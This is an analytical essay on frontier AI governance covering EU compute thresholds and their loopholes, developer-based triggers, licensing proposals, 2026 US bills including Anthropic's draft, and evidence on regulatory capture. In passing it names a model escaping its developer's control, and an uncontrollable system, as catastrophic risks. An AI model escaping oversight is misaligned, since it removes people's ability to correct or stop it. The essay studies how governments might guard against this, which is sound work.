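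Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Its parent body, the AI Office, still moved fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests to developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month, notes that the Commission had not yet even requested technical standards for general-purpose models. In the meantime,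 officials have an industry code of practice to judge against.

### What the count misses

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through models as capable as those it once covered. Lowering the threshold would cover these models again, but it would also bring in many smaller companies and universities, which can increasingly train powerful models because of the same progress and cheaper chips. That would stretch the regulator further. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and suggest reviewing the threshold regularly. They think it could reasonably go up if large models turn out to be safer than people feared. They also mention a moving threshold, for instance one set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model.

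A harder problem emerged in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that "thinks" before it answers. Its performance improves with more computing time per question, none of which counts as training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Heim and Koessler had predicted that improvements after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. By mid-2025 that prediction looked doubtful. They had estimated that later rounds of training used around 1 percent as much compute as the main run, but industry observers soon estimated 10 to 20 percent of the total.

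Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, tried to put numbers on this problem and on three others, so that regulators could adjust for them:

| Technique | How it saves training compute | Suggested adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per answer | The model works longer on each question | Count it. Using 100 to 1,000 times more per answer usually saves about 100 times in training |
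| Reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from an existing one, for example from its answers | Assume a saving of up to 10 times |
| Expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Assume a saving of 20 to 76 percent |
| Heavy fine-tuning | The developer trains a finished model further on selected data | Count it under the US order once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |

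Under Pistillo and Villalobos's adjustment for distillation, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could count as 2 × 10^25, which would put it above the EU threshold. They warn that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. The adjustment for computing used per answer is also hard to apply in practice, because the amount depends on what each user asks and pays for. A regulator could not know that amount before training, and knowing early was one of the main attractions of counting compute.

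The European Commission (2025) dealt with part of the distillation problem in its guidelines for developers. If a company generates private training data with another model, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any it threw away. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt, because nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public data. A developer could therefore train a model on a rival model's published answers without counting the compute used to produce them.

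Each correction makes the count a better guide to capability, but requires officials to know more about how the developer trained the model. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. They think measuring it repeatedly is impractical, and they expect capability tests to detect whatever the count misses. Their position seems more consistent with doubts about regulators' expertise, provided that someone competent runs the tests. The EU has chosen the fuller count and made a small office responsible for enforcing it.

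### Has anyone updated the threshold?

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, which the Commission can do without a new law. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, up from a handful that summer. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

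*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens more models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. The threshold appears to have stayed the same since. The American order also called for regular updates, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

The delay in Brussels could mean that governments are too slow for AI, but it could equally reflect a disagreement about what the threshold is for. The Commission should raise the threshold if it wants to cover only the most advanced models and lower it if it wants to cover every model as capable as GPT-4, a choice that more technical staff would not settle.

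### Regulating the developer instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes that regulation be triggered by characteristics of the developer rather than the model. Dean Ball, who also wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House science office. Their sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

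Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A safe financial product, however, can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it fails. Much of the risk from AI may likewise come from the company. A thief might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage internal systems, or two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. A rule about individual models would not cover these risks. It would also require regulators to define when an altered model becomes a new one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found.

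They think as little of regulators' expertise as Heim and Koessler do. They refer to the government's "dearth of technical expertise" and expect officials' time and attention to stay scarce even if money does not. They argue that generalists can follow which companies spend the most on AI more easily than they can follow training methods, and that the list of big spenders changes slowly. The two pairs of authors hold similar beliefs about the state but recommend different triggers. They disagree mainly about the technology, particularly how long training compute will remain a good guide to what a model can do.

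Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under a spending threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators in banking and labour law already treat commonly controlled firms as one. They also expect such tricks to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to companies that spend far below $1 billion. A compute threshold would also miss those companies if they trained their models with little compute. The two triggers can work together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law that covers any company with at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations could be a sensible intermediate step.

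The spending test reduces the expertise officials need to decide which companies to regulate, but the expertise they need afterwards depends on the duties those companies are given. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave these duties open, with options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences used in the nuclear industry. Under the stricter options, officials would have to judge a company's security, staff vetting and internal use of its own models, which is much harder than checking its spending.

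## Why did some safety advocates ask for licensing?

Officials can use a threshold based on compute or spending to identify which companies to watch. Under licensing, they must also decide whether a company may go ahead, usually before its model is widely used. Licensing therefore requires more expertise than almost any other policy tool, and the advocates who made the fullest case for it in 2023 conceded that governments still had to build that expertise.

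### The request

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could take a licence away from a company that broke safety standards. He also asked for tests of dangerous capabilities and for independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators.

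Others besides Altman wanted licences. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had already called for a licensing regime that would let government ban the free sharing of the most capable models. That October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, now Encode AI, published an open letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which presented licensing as a way to address both present and future harms.

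*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), made the detailed argument in July. Four of its 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Most of the others worked at universities and think tanks. The authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. Still, company staff helped to write the case for one of the heaviest kinds of rules, which counts against the idea that industry ties make people prefer light ones. It fits better with Stigler's expectation that established firms would welcome control over who may enter their industry.

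### Three building blocks

Anderljung and colleagues start from three problems. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect and does not notice. A developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. And capabilities spread quickly, through theft, leaks and imitation. In February 2023, for example, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave its weights to approved researchers. Within a week, people had posted the weights on public websites.

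The proposed regime has three parts:

1. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives write safety standards and keep revising them. Developers would have to assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how well they can control it, let outsiders test it, and keep watching it after release.
2. Regulators get to see what developers are doing, through required reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
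3. Somebody makes companies comply. Governments could encourage voluntary certification, give a supervisor the power to fine companies, or require a licence.

The first two parts are useful without the third, and Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could start on both immediately. They were more cautious about licences, which they considered justified only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. The paper is therefore better described as a case for preparing to license than as a demand for immediate licensing.

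### Permission to release and permission to train

A deployment licence works roughly like drug approval. The developer must show that a model meets the safety standards before releasing it widely. The regulator at least has a finished model to test.

A development licence applies before a model is deployed. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons for wanting one: a thief can steal a model before its release, and a company can use a model internally, or test it on a small group of outsiders, without ever formally deploying it. To get the licence, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

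They admit that approval at this stage is less common but cite precedents. American aviation rules require a special certificate for experimental aircraft. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

Officials who license the release of an AI system must interpret tests of something new and poorly understood, while those who license development mostly check locks, procedures and paperwork, much as an inspector does in a laboratory that handles anthrax. A development licence may therefore be easier for a government to run, though it sounds more drastic, at least if its conditions stay close to security and record-keeping. It becomes much harder to run if officials have to predict what a training run will produce.

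### From "necessary" to "feasible"

Safety advocates who asked for licensing argued that some models could do irreversible harm. In their view, fines and lawsuits come too late and companies' promises are not enough to prevent the harm, so government must be able to refuse permission beforehand.

This argument has a gap regardless of how competent the regulator is. A supervisor can act before a disaster, for example by fining a company for skipping a risk assessment or leaving its model weights unprotected. Licensing changes the default, so that a release waits until an official approves it instead of going ahead unless an official steps in. A slow or confused regulator then holds the company back rather than letting it through.

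The larger problem is that the argument shows why someone would want a good licensing regime, but not that a government can run one. How much this matters depends on how bad the feared harm is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose companies submit 100 models for approval and five are dangerous.

| | Dangerous models refused, of 5 | Safe models refused, of 95 | Safe models refused for each dangerous one |
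|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly skilled regulator | 3 | 19 | about 6 |
| Regulator who refuses a fifth of applications at random | 1 | 19 | 19 |

Licensing is worthwhile if one dangerous release does more damage than about six needless refusals under the skilled regulator, or 19 under the random one. For ordinary product harms, that difference could determine whether licensing is worthwhile. But someone who thinks a dangerous model might kill everyone would find both conditions easily met, so she should want licensing even if the regulator decides at random. This is close to Grace's point that obstruction doesn't require discernment. It also suggests that people can support licensing because of the size of the harm they fear, even if they have no faith in government.

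But the calculation holds only if a model that is refused a license stays out of use and a bad licensing regime does no damage of its own. Anderljung and colleagues were worried about the second condition. They discuss preconditions for strict enforcement and warn that a regulator with too little expertise will know less than the companies it regulates, which makes regulatory capture more likely and meaningful enforcement less likely. They also say that early rules could burden safety research, or could lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

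Their remedies included hiring experts, consulting many interest groups, rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before joining a company they had regulated. They noted that no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed yet. They did not say which agency should hold the power, although a new agency would start with very different staff from an existing one.

### Objections

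Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed the assumption that denying a model a licence keeps it out of use. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that training was becoming so cheap that a government could enforce licensing only through extreme surveillance, and only if other countries did the same. They also expected licensing to concentrate AI in a few companies, so that many products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

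The history of LLaMA supports them to some extent. Shortly after the leak, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting the model to imitate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues cite this case, though they add that later research found such imitations weaker than the original. They could also reply that a licence is useful even if it only delays the spread of a dangerous capability, since society's defences may improve in the meantime. That seems right for dangers such as cyberattacks, where defenders can use the time to fix their software. The argument seems weaker if the danger is a system that nobody can control, because a single unlicensed developer might be enough to cause it.

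In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues examined whether the main proposals for American AI regulation were feasible, and found similar difficulties with disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Each requires government coordination and enforcement, a manageable scope, and standards on which technical experts have not agreed. This is a serious objection to licensing, but it doesn't show that the lighter tools would do better. They may fail differently, since a weak licence might persuade the public that the government has found a model safe, whereas weak disclosure produces reports that few people can use. Anderljung and colleagues raise a similar worry about shallow audits.

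Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that licences strengthen the companies that hold them. In *Licensing AI is not the answer*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2023, he argued that government could impose the useful conditions of a licence, such as a duty of care, without requiring a licence. Wheeler has some faith in government, and has long wanted a new federal agency for digital companies. How much someone trusts government therefore does not necessarily determine whether they support licensing.

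Supporters of licensing take seriously the objection that it could protect incumbents. Altman's threshold would have exempted small developers, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. But an exemption protects a start-up only until it is large enough to compete at the frontier, which is when an established company would most like it delayed.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell raised a different kind of problem. They examined approval regulation, in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government decides whether to grant a licence based partly or wholly on the results. Drug regulation is the standard example, and the AI Now Institute has also studied it as a precedent. A drug is a definite product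 with a known maker, and regulators have learned over decades what to measure. With a frontier model, it is hard to say what the product is, people disagree about which harms are possible, the harms may spread beyond the users, and several companies may share responsibility for the finished system.

Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI rules could overcome some of these problems. They objected mainly to the state of the science, which would hinder a private evaluator as much as a public one. A larger budget for the regulator would help only if some of it paid for better tests.

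### Out of favour and back again

Licensing lost its most prominent supporter in May 2025, when Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a broader shift, in which the federal government came to worry about overregulation and actively opposed state laws on frontier models. Officials had not obviously become less expert in those two years, but the political mood had changed and competition with China had become a more common argument. Altman's reversal is therefore poor evidence that beliefs about competence determine which tool people choose.

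Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pursuing the idea in September 2025, when they proposed a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers could not sell an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it would have had scientists from the start.

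The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the pessimist Nate Soares works, liked the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praised a requirement that the department send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan could recommend licensing, a new agency or even nationalisation. MIRI's support is a good test of the toy calculation, because Soares had concluded from the pandemic that governments would not restrain AI, yet his organisation welcomed a bill to give government a veto. If the alternative is extinction, a small chance that officials will use the veto well may be reason enough to want it.

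*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates another change in mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months began to take them seriously. In June members of Congress circulated the Great American AI Act. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, considered its rules for frontier models the best federal proposal so far, but he opposed the draft as written because it would have overridden too many state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the frontier part separately on 23 July, as the FRONTIER Act. By September Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

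### Who would decide?

By early December Congress had three main proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October.

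| Proposal | Who can stop a model? | On what evidence? | Who does the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, whose approval a company needs before release | Independent assessments | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests against standards set by government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
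| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent assessments | Independent verification organisations |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | A detailed case that the department makes itself | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the companies may pay |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the practical choice may be between approval under a statute and approval without one. A statute could at least specify what officials should look for and give a refused company a basis for appeal.

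Schiff's reasons have more to do with distrust of companies than with trust in officials. In September, Schiff (2026) pointed to social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* as proof of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. He described himself as "far from an expert" and doubted that everyone in Congress had been learning about AI. His bill gives the testing to independent organisations, so the government needs less expertise. Officials must still know enough to recognise a bad assessment, and to refuse a powerful company when a sound assessment justifies it.

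The SAFE AI Act would rely more on the government's own staff. Federal evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release, which addresses the concern that led Anderljung and colleagues to propose development licences. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs defended the plan by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, put more weight on clear rules and "an outside set of eyes", and the two could support the same bill even if they differed in their confidence in government.

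Such powers may have little effect without enough staff. By 2026, OpenAI had published a federal blueprint that would require models to be assessed before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that this requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed, because the agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But there were only about five frontier companies, and the institute thought government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private assessment industry built from nothing. A few good teams might therefore be enough, which makes the problem look more manageable than regulating all of AI. Europe's 36-person evaluation unit shows that a government can start with a small staff, though the unit has struggled to satisfy critics of its pace.

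The other difficulty is timing. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but would lack most of the system for deciding when to do so. Regulators need some of that time to hire people and write standards, but Hashim and colleagues call it "a very, very long wait", given how fast AI is advancing.

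The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The safeguards that Anderljung and colleagues listed, such as waiting periods before officials join industry, protect a regulator from companies but would do little against a president who wanted to favour one developer or punish another.

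### Anthropic's draft

That kind of fear may explain Anthropic's proposal, which would make it unusually hard for the government to stop a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

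The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to officials or evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. The draft would also not let the department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and Bullock expected evaluators who certify themselves to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. In addition, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI.

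Anthropic's spokesperson defended the proposal in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an agency report carried by New Vision. The proposal would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Hashim agrees that some parts, including those on security and automated AI research, improve on the original FRONTIER Act.

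Hashim attributes the weakness to Anthropic's business interests, and describes a company protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz likewise thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about government failing to enforce rules against everyone. Distrust of the administration and commercial interest are hard to separate, because a company might want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department either for protection or to release its models without delay. Self-certification fits both motives too, since a hostile department could misuse a power to choose the evaluators. The draft's limits on states help more in distinguishing the motives, because distrust of the White House does not explain very well why state legislatures and courts should be stopped from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. After the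 criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The government would still need expertise under Anthropic's draft. The Commerce Department would have to build its own technical case, separate from anything the evaluators had said, and prove it to a judge who would not have to defer to its staff. An official who was unsure about a model could withhold approval under the MONITOR Act, but would probably lose in court under Anthropic's draft.

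## What does each side mean by regulatory capture, and what is the evidence for it?

People use the term regulatory capture for two opposite outcomes. In 2023, critics of licensing said it would favor large AI companies by imposing rules too heavy for their rivals to bear. In 2026, critics of Anthropic's draft bill said the company was proposing rules too weak to restrain it. Loosening rules to help rivals can therefore look like capture, as can tightening them to restrain large companies.

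### Three fears

Market-minded critics fear that heavy rules will protect incumbents. Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules that lawmakers write to constrain them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI teaching group fast.ai, warns that regulating in the name of safety could concentrate power. It recommends instead supporting open-source models and regulating high-risk applications of AI.

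Many safety advocates have the opposite fear, that companies will get rules too weak to protect anyone. Most of the AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), who came from government, research and civil society, also worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Their examples included an exemption for a favoured company, and duties imposed on the businesses deploying a model but not on its developer.

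Many consumer and rights advocates fear that talk of future catastrophe will draw attention away from present harms. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that interest in existential risk tied government more closely to industry, and that the resulting safety efforts were mostly voluntary and led by companies. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on tools that generate text and images leaves police, military and surveillance uses ignored. Industry can gain from this kind of capture even if no rule is weakened, because lawmakers are occupied with other issues.

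Each fear counts against different tools:

| Fear | Tools it counts against | Tools it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rules protect incumbents | Licensing, a central AI agency, costly audits for every developer | Courts, private standards, rules on particular uses |
| Weak rules protect nobody | Voluntary commitments, standards that companies write, evaluators that companies choose | Bright-line rules, reports to the public, a regulator with its own experts |
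| Future catastrophe displaces present harm | Laws that cover only frontier models, safety bodies that study only extreme risks | Rules on particular uses, enforcement of existing rights, private rights of action |

Rules on particular uses suit people with the first or third fear, but they worry many people with the second. Experts in three of the interviews said that companies had pushed for regulating uses instead of general-purpose models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose system, another specialises it for a particular field, and a regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. A weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. A likely reason is that the first company does less safety work when the law obliges the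 second to do some. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. The backfiring result concerns weak rules on uses and isn't an argument against strict ones.

### What interviews and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most.

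| Channel of influence | Interviews, of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research centres or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about training data |

Some experts counted the companies' safety frameworks and the White House commitments as agenda-setting, because these promises give lawmakers ideas about what a law should contain. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else and can produce more of the statistics. The staffer also thought that extra technical staff in Congress sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely. This complicates the usual remedy for an ignorant government,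 which is to hire experts. Companies already help pay for some technical posts in government, so an official can absorb the industry's view of the problem while gaining expertise.

The interviews are good evidence of which channels informed people notice but poor evidence of how well each channel works, since an expert can name agenda-setting without knowing whether it changed a single clause. The sample was small and not random, and the prompt may have influenced the answers. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy at the time.

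Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. The experts they interviewed named 14 different goals when asked what the public interest required of AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. The experts might therefore have disagreed about whether a policy was capture, even if they agreed on what a company had done.

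*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection of articles about capture that the researchers had gathered. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

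Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the Reuters set. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because the first depends on what the researchers chose to collect and the second on what Reuters reports, and much lobbying never reaches the news. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

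Birhane and colleagues also use a broader idea of capture. Breaking existing law, including copyright and privacy law, is among their most frequent mechanisms. A company that breaks copyright law may harm the public, but it has not necessarily steered a regulator. By Wei and colleagues' definition, many of the 249 instances would be attempts at capture, opportunities for it, or ordinary wrongdoing.

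The study is more useful as a record of the arguments in circulation. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Both are arguments for fewer rules, so they fit the fear of weak regulation much better than the fear that incumbents want heavy regulation, at least from late 2023 to early 2025.

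Neither study measures effects on policy, and Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether the mechanisms change regulatory outcomes. Showing that would require knowing what a rule said before and after a company intervened, and why the company's request was the likely cause. Research on public comments comes a little closer. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 sets of federal proposals and requests for information, and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. This is evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material, though only in public comments. Tran and colleagues also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length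 to protect itself in court without changing the rule in response.

Companies can also influence law through engineering. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies gain legal influence from techniques they present as solutions to worries about privacy, fairness and safety, including encryption, model evaluations and alignment methods (ways of making a system behave as its developers intend). For example, a company that trains a model without moving data off its users' phones might argue that privacy regulators have little left to inspect. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, one of the paper's findings is that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

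This argument applies to both the fear of weak rules and the fear of a distorted agenda. It is uncomfortable for safety advocates, who helped develop some of the techniques. But a technique can work as claimed and still be convenient for the company, so its convenience alone does not prove capture.

### Are safety advocates the "Baptists"?

R Street sees safety advocates as Yandle's sincere "Baptists" and describes how they could help large companies get heavy rules. In its account, advocates reach lawmakers who know little about AI and persuade them to see it mainly as a source of danger. Companies then work on the details, for instance by defining the legal categories so that the costs fall on someone else. Politicians can support the resulting rules at little political risk because the advocates have already made the moral case.

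R Street also explains that large AI companies face so much competition that they might welcome such rules as a way to raise their rivals' costs. Five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80 percent since 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) similarly argues that safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage, and describes the harms and injustices that could follow.

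These arguments establish a motive and an opportunity, but they don't show that any AI rule has worked this way. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said developers weren't seeking such protection because they had not yet commercialised their products, but they have since done so. The other said regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is a good answer to worries about the cost of an audit, since any company that can afford the training can also afford the audit. It is less convincing for licensing, because a rival with enough money might still lose months waiting for permission.

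Political spending is a rough test of whether incumbents want heavy rules, because some of those that do should be paying to get them. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023 and that industry hired 85 percent of them. These figures show who can afford lobbyists, but not what the lobbyists asked for. A congressional staffer they interviewed said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

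Campaign money is easier to assign to a side. Birhane and colleagues report that in 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta backed a new super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Anthropic has funded the other side. Shitlist Pro's *The AI Safety Racket Goes Full Tammany Hall*, a hostile and unsigned opinion piece, says that the company gave $20 million to a super PAC called Public First Action. That group was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favours AI safety rules, win a seat in Congress. Leading the Future, a rival super PAC with AI industry money, had already spent $1.1 million on advertisements against him.

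Companies have spent on both sides, and more of the money seems to have gone to opposing rules than to supporting them, though the figures are incomplete. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the Baptist argument, in which the large companies as a group buy regulation. Anthropic's spending fits that argument better, but it also fits a company that sincerely believes AI is dangerous. The former congressional staffer suggested another motive: large companies that support regulation may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to pay for it too.

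Anthropic's draft bill shows that a company can pay for a campaign for AI rules and still propose rules that would be hard to enforce against it. Someone looking only for excessive regulation would miss this.

### The dispute among people worried about catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe from AI also disagree about whether capture should deter them from supporting regulation. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post of very short stories about rules going wrong, argued that anyone proposing a policy should actively look for its downsides. Tabarrok (2024) went further in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, arguing that government involvement would probably make the worst risks worse.

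Tabarrok's argument is mainly about incentives, so better-trained officials would not fix the problem he describes. He argues that governments have little reason to care about most of the harm from a global catastrophe, because it falls outside any one country and after the next election, but that they have strong reasons to build military AI. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, since governments regulated civilian power strictly while racing each other to build weapons. He also expects governments to turn even successful advocacy to other ends. American environmentalists won a powerful law on environmental review in the 1970s, and by his account it now obstructs solar and wind farms while exempting some oil and gas projects.

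He saw the same thing happening to AI safety at the May 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. This is slight evidence against the third fear, since a senator turned a warning about catastrophe into a concern about the present.

Several readers thought that Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate badly by default. One, with a libertarian past, listed rules that had worked, including the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol. Yandle found that bootleggers, the interests that profit from a rule, had backed the same Act, so it may be a case of weak capture, in which industry distorts a law but the law still does more good than harm. Another reader pointed out that other interest groups will lobby in any case, so advocates are choosing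 whether anyone argues for reducing catastrophic risk, not between a captured government and no government.

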